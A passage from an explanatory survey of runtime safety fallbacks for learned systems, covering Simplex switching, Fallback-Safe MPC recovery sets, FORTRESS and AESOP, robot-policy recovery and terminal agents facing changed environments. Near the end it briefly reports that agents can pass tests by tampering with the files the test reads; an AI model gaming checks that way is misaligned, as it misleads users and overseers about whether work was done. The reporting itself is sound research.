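In practice, the system waits until recovery is nearly the only option left. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 141 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the jet loses 212 metres before it starts to pull up. If it then pulls up at a steady 4 times the acceleration of gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses another 300 metres. The recovery therefore has to start about 510 metres above the ground, plus a buffer. Starting at 1,000 metres would be safer in any single emergency, but would interrupt every pilot who deliberately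 dives to 800 metres.

A smaller buffer needs a better prediction. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers had adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recoveries and the altitude buffers since 2010 to widen the protection and reduce nuisances. The problem is not closed: Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that the literature still gives too little attention to it. An FAA-sponsored report on fitting Auto GCAS to small civil aircraft has the same pair of goals, a minimal chance of unsafe behaviour and a limited rate of nuisances. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

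A learned policy cannot switch off its own backup system out of annoyance, but the people who operate it can.

### Predicted danger or novelty

The decision modules above all switch when a model of the system predicts danger, whereas a novelty monitor responds to unfamiliar situations, and the two triggers fail in different cases.

Predicting danger works well when the nominal policy makes a bad choice in conditions that the model covers. If the policy accelerates towards the staircase in a dry, familiar corridor, the decision module computes that the robot is about to leave R, and it brakes. A novelty monitor may raise no alarm, because the images and motion are familiar.

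On a wet floor, the monitor has the advantage because it can detect the slide. A decision module with a dry-floor model, like a safety filter with the same model, still predicts a short stopping distance. The module also does nothing about failures that break no safety rule, such as leaving the parcel at the wrong door.

Replacing the switching rule with a novelty alarm would lose the guarantee, because the alarm does not indicate whether the system is still in R and may come too late for the backup controller to help. Letting either the rule or the alarm trigger a switch keeps the guarantee, because the backup controller can safely take over from any state in R. The only drawback is that the system switches to the backup more often.

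A better use of the alarm is to change what the decision module assumes. Suppose an alarm about the robot's motion makes the module assume braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared. By the same calculation as before, the robot must switch at 2.72 metres from the staircase instead of 0.795. If the alarm comes 3 metres away, there is still time to switch, but at 2 metres even immediate braking is too late because the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop.

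*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which the monitor checks whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. As uncertainty grows, the system can tighten its operating conditions, block individual actions or give control to the backup controller.

### The premises of the guarantee

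The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the model of the system and its surroundings is correct, the decision module measures the state correctly, the switch happens in time, and the backup controller works from the state in which it takes over. Novelty can violate any of these assumptions, but some kinds violate none.

| What is new | Premise it breaks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green walls, when the decision module locates the robot with a laser | None | The policy may behave badly, but the switch still works |
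| A smudged camera that the module also relies on | Correct state | The module applies the right rule to the wrong position |
| A wet floor, worn brakes or a heavy load | Correct model, and often a working backup | The true recoverable region is smaller than the computed one |
| A cluttered scene that overloads the computer | Timely switch | The backup controller takes over outside R |
| A path with sharper turns than the engineers tested | Working backup | The backup controller starts from a state that nobody checked |

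With the green walls, the nominal policy may be far outside its training data, but the proof does not depend on the policy, so no novelty alarm is needed to keep the robot off the stairs. The other cases need more care.

#### Measuring the state

If the robot overestimates its distance from the staircase by 0.3 metres, the module switches at a true distance of 0.495 metres, and the robot reaches the top stair at about 0.5 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this error by adding its maximum to the switching distance, if they know that maximum. But a camera-based estimate may exceed its usual error in a novel visual scene. A laser scanner or wheel sensors may still work there, which is a reason to give the decision module its own sources of information.

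#### Switching in time

If the computer freezes for half a second when the robot should switch, the robot travels another 0.75 metres and is about 5 centimetres from the edge. Sha therefore lists timeliness among the properties engineers must verify. Another is protection, which means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them does not also crash the decision module.

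Musau and colleagues ran their check under ordinary Linux, which does not enforce deadlines. They estimated whether another round of calculation would fit in the remaining time and accepted that the program would occasionally be late.

#### Novel dynamics

Novel dynamics are the hardest case because they undermine the calculation. On the wet floor, the module switches at 0.795 metres as the proof requires and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can, but the robot still reaches the staircase at about 1.2 metres per second. This happens without any component malfunctioning, because the proof assumes a dry floor.

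Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex architecture handles software failures well, but that a design for the intact system may not work if a physical failure changes the dynamics.

Black-Box Simplex has the same weakness. It does not require a proof about the backup controller, but its decision module simulates plans with a model. Mehmood and colleagues argue that conventional control theory also assumes an accurate model, so they do not consider the requirement overly burdensome. Their argument is reasonable for a factory machine in known conditions. It is less convincing for a robot with a novelty monitor, because its developers expected conditions they had not modelled.

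One remedy is to model a range of conditions. If engineers assume that braking may be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 metres per second squared, the proof covers both floors. Mehmood and colleagues ran this kind of check on their seven robots, allowing small disturbances to every position and velocity at each step. It took about 2 milliseconds, so computing time was not the obstacle.

The drawback is that the robot would have to brake 2.72 metres from every staircase, even on dry days, and might hardly move in a narrow lobby. The proof also stops applying if braking falls outside the range, for example to 0.2 metres per second squared after somebody spills oil.

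A novelty score on the dynamics can help here by measuring the gap between predicted and real motion. If the gap exceeds what the range allows, the model is wrong, and the system can respond before it reaches danger. But poor grip affects the score only after the wheels have slipped, which may not happen until the robot brakes.

The operational design domain does not solve the problem either. Hodge and colleagues note that safety claims hold only within this domain, and that in complex environments it is difficult to recognise when a system has left it. Even a perfect check of the domain's limits would miss the wet floor, which lies inside them. The developers have to compare the conditions the proof assumes with those the domain includes, then close the gap or accept that the guarantee covers only part of the robot's job.

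### Where verification stands

Researchers can prove properties of some small neural networks and some systems that contain them. Zheng and colleagues report that verification is still very hard to scale to large models, and that it is often unclear what property to prove. Because realistic systems with learned components cannot yet be completely verified, they recommend putting a Simplex layer around the learned component and concentrating proofs on the parts small enough to check.

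That layer cannot check every property, because some depend on information that is unavailable during operation, such as the grip of the floor ahead of the robot, and others take too long to evaluate. Engineers can tune a switching threshold on test data, but Zheng and colleagues stress that this provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. If conditions shift, that evidence may no longer apply, even if the system has not yet done anything unsafe.

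Jäger and colleagues mapped the recoverable region for their delivery robot by running simulations from a grid of starting states. This method can miss a bad state between the grid points or a path unlike the 100 random ones in the simulations. On the square track, the robot strayed further than the 0.681 metres that the map allowed, reaching 0.708 metres with the fully trained policy and 0.936 metres with the undertrained one. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that their analysis had not covered. The robot still stayed within its 1-metre limit in every simulated run, with about 6 centimetres to spare in the worst one.

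## Keeping a safe fallback within reach when perception fails

The novelty that sets off an alarm can also disable the sensing the fallback needs. If heavy rain blurs the images from which a delivery drone's neural network estimates its position, the drone may have to land without knowing whether there is a field or a road below it.

A fallback that starts early enough can still fail if the agent lacks the right sensor. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A learned safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With both a thermal and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20. This version often intervened well before the limit, but it had learned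 the wrong fallback manoeuvre.

The camera-only arm never had a way to measure temperature, so these trials did not involve a sensor failure. Kim and colleagues partly closed this gap by training a third version to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. Given only ordinary images in the trials, this version lifted the pan all 20 times, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the version with a thermal camera.

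### What the machine can still measure

Sinha and colleagues designed their 2023 method, Fallback-Safe MPC, for machines that can lose their vision at any moment. They separate two sources of information. The perception system produces an estimate x̂_t of the true state x_t at each step t, and this estimate can become arbitrarily bad. The fallback measurement is whatever the machine can still measure correctly after the perception system has failed:

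y_t = g(x_t) for all t ≥ 0,

where g is a known function. For their simulated quadrotor, y_t consists of the tilt and the velocity, which come from internal sensors. For a taxiing aircraft, it is only the speed.

The fallback measurement does not determine the full state. A drone can have the same tilt and velocity above a field as above a road, so it needs the camera to tell the two apart. Adding up velocity over time gives a rough position, but the errors accumulate. In the quadrotor simulation, wind can push the drone sideways at about 0.33 metres per second. If it tries to hover without the camera in the middle of a 20-metre-wide space, it could reach the edge in about 30 seconds.

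### Recovery sets

With so little information, a machine cannot stay safe everywhere, but there may be some states in which it can. Sinha and colleagues call a set X_R of safe states a recovery set under a recovery policy π_R if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every disturbance w in W.

Here f gives the next state from the current state, the action and a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and W contains every disturbance that the engineers allow for. Once the machine is in the set, the policy keeps it there under any disturbance in W. The safe sets in the Simplex architecture have the same property, but a recovery policy must keep the machine in the set using only g(x), the fallback measurement.

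The landed quadrotor described earlier is the simplest example, and its recovery policy is to do nothing. It needs no camera to avoid a mid-air collision, and engineers can exclude roads as landing places by leaving them out of the set.

A drone that loses its vision while trying to land needs a different recovery set. Sinha and colleagues use all states at least 2 metres above the ground, with a policy that keeps the drone level and climbing slowly. This policy needs only the drone's tilt and velocity, provided the sky above is empty. Engineers can find such sets by insight and check the condition offline, or compute them with existing algorithms.

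### Planning two paths at once

A recovery set helps only if the machine can reach it after the alarm. A drone flying fast over the middle of a wide road may have no safe landing place within range, even if its engineers have mapped the surrounding fields. During normal flight, the drone therefore always has to stay close enough to a recovery set to reach it.

Fallback-Safe MPC does this with model predictive control (MPC), a method that uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first one and then plans again. The designer first chooses a tolerance E, the set of perception errors that count as normal. An estimate is reliable if the error e_t = x_t − x̂_t lies in E. Otherwise there is a perception fault. Each step then goes as follows:

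1. The system reads the estimate x̂_t, the fallback measurement y_t and the novelty score.
2. If there is no alarm, the planner computes two plans of T + 1 steps: a nominal plan towards the goal, which may use the estimate, and a fallback plan, which may use only the fallback measurement.
3. The planner accepts only a fallback plan that respects every safety limit along the way and ends in the recovery set, for every disturbance in W and every error in E.
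4. The two plans must have the same first action. The system executes it and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
5. If the alarm comes at the next step, the system stops planning and follows the stored fallback plan. When it reaches the recovery set, the recovery policy takes over.

The shared first action keeps the stored fallback plan usable. If the nominal plan began by accelerating towards the road and the fallback plan began by braking, one step of acceleration would put the drone in a state that the fallback plan did not account for. With a shared first action, the drone is still on the fallback path when the next step begins.

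Because the planner needs a fallback plan only from the current state, it interferes less than a rule that always keeps the machine within a fixed distance of a recovery set. The planner can pursue its own goal or stay as close as possible to the actions proposed by another controller, such as a reinforcement learning policy.

The stored plan resembles the one in Black-Box Simplex, but that architecture still uses state measurements after the switch, while this plan has to work without the camera.

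### The safety theorem

Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within its safety limits at every step, before and after the alarm, under three conditions:

- The planner finds a solution at the first step, and no alarm sounds at that step.
- The model of the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbances are correct, and the fallback measurement is exact.
- There is no perception fault before the step at which the alarm sounds. In symbols, x_t − x̂_t ∈ E for all t < t_fail, where t_fail is the step of the alarm.

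The proof works by induction. Suppose the system has a valid fallback plan at step t and executes its first action. The remaining actions, followed by one step of the recovery policy, form a valid fallback plan at step t + 1, because the recovery policy never leaves the recovery set. The planner may find a better plan, but it always has this one. When the alarm goes off, the machine follows the stored plan to the recovery set.

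The theorem holds however wrong the perception system is after the alarm, because the drone no longer uses its estimates. But it depends heavily on when the alarm comes. If a fault and its alarm occur at the same step, the drone uses the plan from the step before, which was based on a reliable estimate. If the alarm comes one step later, the stored plan is based on a faulty estimate and the guarantee no longer holds. An older plan would not help, since the drone has since taken an action that was not part of it.

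A monitor that always raised the alarm would satisfy the third condition, but the drone could never do its job. Sinha and colleagues calibrate their monitor with conformal prediction, which limits the chance of a missed fault and makes the theorem's guarantee probabilistic.

### Two quadrotor simulations

Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. The planner made a decision every 0.15 seconds and planned 11 steps (1.65 seconds) ahead. In normal operation, the simulated camera located the drone to within 5 centimetres in each direction. After a failure, it reported random positions up to 10 metres from the centre.

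In the first test, the drone tried to land by camera, and the camera failed after 1.5 seconds. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew up to open air. A robust planner, tested for comparison, allowed for wind and small camera errors but assumed the errors would stay small. It kept following the random positions from the failed camera and crashed into the ground.

In the second test, the drone had to fly to a goal on the other side of a road 2 metres wide, within a space 20 metres wide and 4 metres high. Without its camera, it could not avoid the edges of the space, so the fallback was to land off the road. The recovery set had two separate parts, one on each side of the road. At every step, the planner solved one problem for each side and chose the workable solution with the lower objective value.

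The drone approached the road with a landing plan for the near side, slowed down, and crossed only after it found a landing plan for the far side. A comparison planner flew the drone normally and worked out a fallback only after the camera failed, starting from the last good estimate. By then no safe landing was within reach, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

The second comparison shows that recognizing a failure is different from keeping a safe fallback within reach. The naive planner had immediate information about the failure and the road's location, but it failed because its earlier flight path had left it with no good option. A better monitor or emergency plan could not have made up for that.

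The drone has to slow down before the road to keep a landing place within reach. If the road were too wide for any 1.65-second plan to reach the far side, the drone would keep its plan for the near side and never cross. A longer planning horizon would help it reach further, but its position would become more uncertain with every extra step.

Each test illustrates the method in a single scenario, and the monitor was perfect because the simulator compared each estimate with the true position. The tests support the claim that a planner has to prepare its fallback in advance, but they do not measure how often the method would work on a real drone, where the monitor makes mistakes.

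### How much perception error to tolerate

The designer chooses the tolerance E. Raising it makes flight more cautious in normal conditions, because the planner must allow for a worse estimate at every step, while lowering it means more estimates count as faults and the fallback starts more often.

The caution can be calculated from the formula that Sinha and colleagues give for linear systems. Take a drone with the wind of their simulation, which can move it 5 centimetres sideways per step, and let the camera error be at most ε in each direction. From one step to the next, the estimate can end up 0.05 + 2ε metres from where the plan predicted it: 0.05 from the wind, ε because the old estimate was off in one direction, and ε because the new one is off in the other. A fallback plan has to survive 11 such steps plus one last error of ε. If the small disturbances to speed and tilt are left out,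 the plan must aim for a landing place at least

11 × (0.05 + 2ε) + ε = 0.55 + 23ε metres

from the edge of the road.

| Tolerated camera error (ε) | Distance from the road's edge |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1.01 m |
| 5 cm | 1.70 m |
| 10 cm | 2.85 m |

Wind accounts for only 0.55 metres of each distance. Most of the rest allows for replanning, because the old plan must still pass the planner's check under each new estimate. The drone would drift less when flying blind, since camera errors after the alarm cannot affect its path.

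In the table, the smallest tolerance requires the least clearance. But if the camera is ordinarily off by up to 5 centimetres, a tolerance of 2 centimetres counts errors that occur in perfect weather as faults, and a monitor that detected them all would keep triggering landings. These alarms are disruptive because Fallback-Safe MPC has no way to return to normal operation after a fault. A tolerance of 5 centimetres avoids them but requires another 69 centimetres of clearance. Only a more accurate camera allows the designer to reduce both the alarms and the clearance.

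### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds when perception fails but the world otherwise behaves as modelled. Novel dynamics can make both the model and the fallback measurement wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's fallback measurement is its wheel speed and its recovery set contains all stationary states outside the forklift lane. If the robot brakes hard on a wet floor, its wheels may lock. The measured speed is then zero while the robot is still sliding towards the stairs, so the recovery policy starts too early. An accelerometer, or a laser scanner that measures the distance to the walls, would make the measurement more reliable.

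The recovery set also has to be correct. The simulated drone knew exactly where the road began and ended, and no person or parked car ever occupied its landing places. Even in this simple case, a camera error can make a drone that has landed, and will stay landed, appear to be outside the recovery set, and the planner might then find no valid plan. Sinha and colleagues therefore also start the fallback whenever the planner has no solution, though they did not see the problem occur in their simulations.

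Nonlinear systems are even harder. For these, Sinha and colleagues propose sampling possible disturbances and errors and checking the plan against each. A plan can pass this check and still fail under a combination that was not sampled, so the proof no longer strictly applies.

The assumed error bounds can easily fail in real flights. *SANDO* (2026) describes a planner for flight among moving obstacles that keeps its previous trajectory when replanning fails. In the most crowded flight, 21.5% of replanning attempts failed. The aircraft never flew on an old trajectory for more than 0.7 seconds and never reached the end of one. But its estimates of the obstacles were off by 0.29 to 0.43 metres in several experiments, so the formal guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware".

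Some recent designs still assume that a fallback is always available. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses an ordered set of four responses, starting with a braking manoeuvre that the developers verify offline for every state in the operating envelope. That is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a known floor. The drone over the road has no such manoeuvre, so its planner has to look for a new fallback at every step.

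### Later work

Fallback-Safe MPC treats vision loss as permanent, although a drone can sometimes regain vision by moving. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) simulated quadrotors with two kinds of camera failure. In a timed blackout, the images returned after 8 seconds wherever the drone was. In a dark zone 1.35 metres long, they returned only when the drone left the zone. The drone could not distinguish the two at the moment of failure.

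A drone that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with a timed blackout but none of the 96 with a dark zone. Zhang and Jiao therefore made the drone brake and back up about half a metre along its own path. It typically stopped about 0.2 metres inside the zone, so backing up took it out however long the zone was. If the images returned, the drone rejoined its route and flew through the zone without repeating the manoeuvre. If they did not, it waited and eventually carried on.

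With this module and a stored map of the surroundings, the drone completed 93 of 96 flights with a timed blackout and 85 of 96 with a dark zone. The same controller without the module completed 70 and 69. The module added a median delay of 12.7 seconds in the blackout flights and 9.4 seconds in the dark-zone flights, on a route that took 32 seconds. It also worked on a learned flight controller without retraining, and raised that controller's completion rate in the worse of the two conditions by 17.7 percentage points to 86.5%.

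These are completion rates in simulation, with no proof that the drone stays safe. Continuing blind after a wait is a risk that Fallback-Safe MPC would rule out. It works on a slow flight around a circle of 1 metre radius, where a small position error does little harm, but it would be a poor choice over a road.

*SEAMLiS* (2026) applies a reachable fallback to where a robot points its camera. A robot exploring an unknown space needs to turn its camera towards areas it has not yet seen, but it also has to keep the path ahead in view. At each step, the method checks a candidate plan that turns the camera freely for a while, then switches to a backup that points it in the direction of travel. The plan is valid only if the robot stays safe throughout and ends in a known safe set. If the plan is not valid, the robot uses the backup.

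Other work does not require engineers to specify the recovery set by hand. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring (2026)* describes a monitor that learns to predict whether a walking humanoid robot can still keep its balance after a push. Under the strongest pushes, it gave a confident warning an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground, which may be enough time to soften the fall. A learned boundary can cover movements for which nobody could write down a recovery set, but it has not been proven correct.

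The problem is harder when the drone has several recovery sets and needs time to choose one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) combines a fast novelty detector with a slow language model that determines whether the anomaly matters and where the drone should go. In one simulated flight, the language model's output came 1.5 seconds after the alarm. Fallback-Safe MPC does not account for this delay, and by then the drone could no longer reach the same places as when the alarm was raised.

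While AESOP waits for the answer, it slows and lowers the drone so that it can still reach every recovery set, or resume its flight if the anomaly turns out to be harmless. In simulations, the drone landed in the chosen recovery set every time. Engineers still had to list the recovery sets in advance, which works for a drone with a few marked landing places but not for one that finds a flooded field or a crowd on its usual landing site.

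## Choosing a fallback for situations nobody anticipated

Engineers chose all the fallbacks described so far before deployment. These fallbacks work only if the conditions the engineers had in mind still hold, and a novelty alarm is a reason to doubt that. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that has to avoid a large fire truck. If it follows a seemingly sensible instruction to land in a parking lot, it could crash into people there or come down on a burning building.

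A longer list of fallbacks doesn't solve the problem, because many hazards come from combinations. An inspection robot can safely walk past a person or a ladder, but if it bumps a ladder with a person on it, that person may fall. With 100 kinds of object, engineers would have to consider 4,950 pairs. The hazard may also be unrelated to what triggered the alarm, as when a robot backs away from an unfamiliar machine and trips over a cable.

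### Trying fixed actions in order

One approach is to give the robot a few general-purpose actions and let it try them until the alarm stops. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) does this for robots that navigate by camera. Its policies learned by imitating 30 hours of human-driven trips, and the novelty score comes from the policy's internal summary of each image. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that raised the score.

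After an alarm, the system divides the heatmap into left, centre and right. If the unfamiliar region is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of tries, the robot stops and asks for help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure, and compared it with a version that chose its recovery actions at random.

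| What went wrong | Correct response | Handled with the heatmap | Handled with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera images went black | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| The path was a dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Clutter blocked the path, but there was a way out | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| A moving obstacle appeared close by | Recover | 85% | 55% |

The heatmap helped most with moving obstacles, where the robot has little time to correct a mistake. In clutter, the difference was only 4 trials out of 20, which could be chance. Some failures there happened because the heatmap highlighted the wrong region and steered the robot back into the clutter.

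With black images, both versions took exactly 5 seconds to ask for help, because the robot first had to use up its tries. It moved without sight during that time, which is tolerable in an empty corridor but not beside a staircase. Backtracking also assumes that reversed commands retrace the path, but on a wet floor the delivery robot's wheels would slip differently on the way back.

Stopping and waiting for a person is usually safe for a slow ground robot, but a drone above a busy road needs to find a safe place to go.

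### Reasoning before the alarm

AESOP, the 2024 system from the previous section, used a language model to choose the fallback. The model began reasoning only after the alarm and picked from a fixed list of recovery sets.

FORTRESS, the system that Ganai and colleagues built a year later, does the slow reasoning during normal operation and finds its own landing places. Before any alarm, it does the following:

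1. It takes short descriptions of fallback strategies, such as "empty flat roofs", which engineers or a language model write. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, marks matching points in the camera image. The system stores their coordinates.
2. It asks a language model for ways in which things could go wrong in this environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".
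3. It uses an embedding model to turn these failure modes into vectors, along with descriptions of scenes in which the robot has operated safely. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
4. For each failure mode, it sets a threshold Δ. This is the largest distance that still leaves at least a share 1 − α of the safe descriptions that far from the failure mode or further. With 100 safe descriptions and α = 0.05, at least 95 of them lie at Δ or beyond.

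After the alarm, an object detector names what is near each point on a possible path, and the embedding model turns the names into a vector. The point counts as unsafe if

Δ − d > 0,

where d is the distance between that vector and the failure mode's. A path planner then looks for a route to a stored landing place that avoids both these regions and physical obstacles. If there is none, the system tries the next strategy.

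On a drone's onboard computer, checking a description took 0.011 seconds on average and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. Finding landing places, listing failure modes and calibrating thresholds after the alarm as well would have added 13 to 27 seconds, depending on the models. At 5 metres per second, the drone would travel about 6.5 metres while checking and planning, compared with at least 67 metres if it did all the steps after the alarm. It still needs something safe to do for those 1.3 seconds, such as following a stored fallback plan.

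#### How well it recognises unsafe scenes

Ganai and colleagues measured how well the distance check separates safe from unsafe descriptions, and compared it with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. They wrote synthetic descriptions for boats and cars, and collected real data by sending an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through a room under construction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe scenes caught and the share of safe scenes accepted, so random guessing scores 0.5.

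| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal | Unsafe ANYmal scenes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 59% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 82% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 51% |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 89% |

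In each domain, the best embedding model beat every language model. Listing about ten specific failure modes was essential. A version that measured only the distance to the word "Safe" scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

But a different embedding model did best in each domain. Each of the three scored 0.73 or less in at least one domain, while o3-mini never scored below 0.83. FORTRESS therefore has the advantage only if its developers pick the right embedding model for the environment, which requires examples of unsafe scenes from that environment. Those are scarce for a robot that has rarely failed.

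#### Planning a landing

In a simulated city with fire trucks, people and cars, a drone had to land on a building. FORTRESS produced successful and safe plans more often than either a planner based on AESOP or an adaptation of Safe-Lang, an earlier method that has the robot avoid regions described in words. All three got their landing places from the same kind of model, so the difference came from how they handled hazards on the way. The test covered only one strategy, so it does not show how well FORTRESS moves from one strategy to the next.

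The vision-language model sometimes chose poor landing places, such as points near people or cars, or spots so tight that landing would take a complex manoeuvre. A roof can also fill with people after the system has stored it as a landing place. The later check has to catch these errors, which it can do only if the object detector detects the people.

### Learned recovery in robot policies

Fixed actions and landing places get a robot to safety, but they don't finish its task. Several methods from 2026 try to get robot arms to finish the task as well. These arms are controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (September 2026), a benchmark for recovery after failure, describes the problem as largely unexplored.

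*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) switches to a stronger policy. A small model controls the robot arm while a probe, a small network trained on the model's internal activations, estimates whether the attempt will fail. If the estimate crosses a threshold, a model about nine times as large takes over for the steps the probe flags.

In 700 simulated episodes, the small model alone failed 646 times, or 92% of the time. Switching when the alarm went off rescued 10.1% of those failures. Switching at random moments, for about the same share of steps, rescued 5.1%, so the alarm's timing roughly doubled the number of rescues. Nine in ten failures still remained. Few developers would deploy a policy that fails 92% of the time, and it is unclear how much the method would improve a good one.

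Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, keep the same policy and change its goal. Their policy generates an image of the near future and then moves towards it. After a disturbance, such as a shifted bowl, the scene is unfamiliar and the policy tends to generate poor images. Before starting a task, the policy therefore generates 12 images of the task going well. When something goes wrong, a small trained network picks the new goal from up to five of these images.

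In tests with one deliberate disturbance per episode, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the researchers started the recovery at the moment of the disturbance. When the system had to detect the trouble itself, the rate rose to only 64.4%, less than half the improvement. Shin and colleagues also excluded irreversible cases, such as damaged objects or objects that had left the workspace, where there may be no way back to a familiar future.

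*Rewind-IL* (2026) describes a method that detects when the policy's successive predictions of its own actions become too inconsistent. It then moves the robot back to an earlier checkpoint that the system has identified as safe, clears the policy's stored plans and restarts from there. Moving the arm back doesn't undo what it did to the world, so rewinding helps after a missed grasp but not after a spilled drink. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) argue in *RESCUE* that whether a state is recoverable depends on the available response as well as on the state.

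The list of responses can also grow with experience. In *Recova* (2026), an AI agent diagnoses a failure, selects or develops a correction, checks whether it worked, and saves successful corrections for reuse. If no suitable recovery exists, a human demonstrates one, so the agent may still need help the first time it encounters a problem.

### Agents without a designated fallback

Software agents often have neither a novelty monitor nor a list of responses, so they have to notice changes and work out what to do themselves. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines this in terminal agents, which are language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

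The researchers started from tasks that an agent had already solved. They identified an assumption behind the solution and changed the environment to make it false, but kept the instructions and the success test the same. In one task, the usual command for starting a server in the background stopped working, though the agent could still start the server another way. They tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, with five attempts at each.

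The average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. The researchers kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so these figures measure how well agents cope with disruptive changes, not how often changes are disruptive.

On the first set, a language model judged how far each attempt had got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully changed its method in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

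Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, between 11% and 31% of attempts ended immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. A simple fallback would be for the agent to report the problem and stop after a set number of failed tries, as the navigation robot does. It would not complete more tasks, but the user would know that the work was unfinished.

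An agent can also pass a test without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the files the test reads. Singh and colleagues discarded a changed task if any of their trial runs included an attempt to do this, even a failed one. That makes the success rates more meaningful, but it removes the tasks most likely to lead to cheating, so the results cannot show how often agents cheat when the intended method is blocked.

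Training can improve adaptation. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 36.3% of the original tasks and 7.1% of the changed ones. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised these figures to 56.9% and 11.1%. When the researchers replaced half of those training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the model solved 59.8% of the original tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones.

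### Can a model judge safety in a situation that is new?

FORTRESS and AESOP both rely on a model's judgement when the robot's policy has become unreliable. The main argument for doing so is that a situation can be new relative to the policy's training data but not the model's. The ANYmal had no record of meeting a person on a ladder, but a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of people falling off ladders.

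This argument is weaker when the model must judge something it cannot observe. In FORTRESS, the safety check receives only the names of nearby objects. If clear liquid covers a grey floor, the object detector may report an empty corridor, which resembles the descriptions of safe scenes. Ganai and colleagues list varying surface friction and wind among the factors that future versions could handle. If the novelty is a smudged lens, the object detector fails along with the policy.

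The thresholds don't solve this problem because the system calibrates them only on safe scenes, which limits how often it rejects familiar kinds of safe scenes but not how often it accepts dangerous ones. In the construction room, even the best embedding model missed 18% of the unsafe scenes. If a path passes three hazards and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all three is 0.82³, or about 55%.

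A model can also fail to question its own conclusion. In one of the changed terminal tasks, an agent had to count the errors and warnings in log files whose text encoding had changed, so ordinary searches found nothing. GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated the searches and reported that the words were absent. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini counted correctly because it checked its conclusion with a different method, inspecting the raw bytes, and found the new encoding.

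Using a model's judgement to rule out options is therefore safer than using it to approve them. If the model wrongly rejects a safe roof, the drone can use another one, but if the model accepts a burning roof, the drone may be lost. Before landing, the drone should confirm the choice with a sensor that does not depend on the model, such as a depth sensor to detect obstacles or a thermal camera to detect fire.

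A model can also reject too many safe options. GPT-4o accepted only 40% of the safe scenes in the construction room. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would reject three safe roofs in a row about 22% of the time. The drone would then need a last resort that does not depend on the model, such as hovering away from obstacles and calling an operator while its battery lasts.

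## Slowing down as uncertainty grows

A fallback can leave the nominal policy in control and reduce the machine's speed as the novelty score rises. Under this graded caution, the delivery robot slows a little in a slightly unfamiliar corridor and much more in a very unfamiliar one. Under all-or-nothing switching, a small increase that takes the score past the threshold triggers the full fallback.

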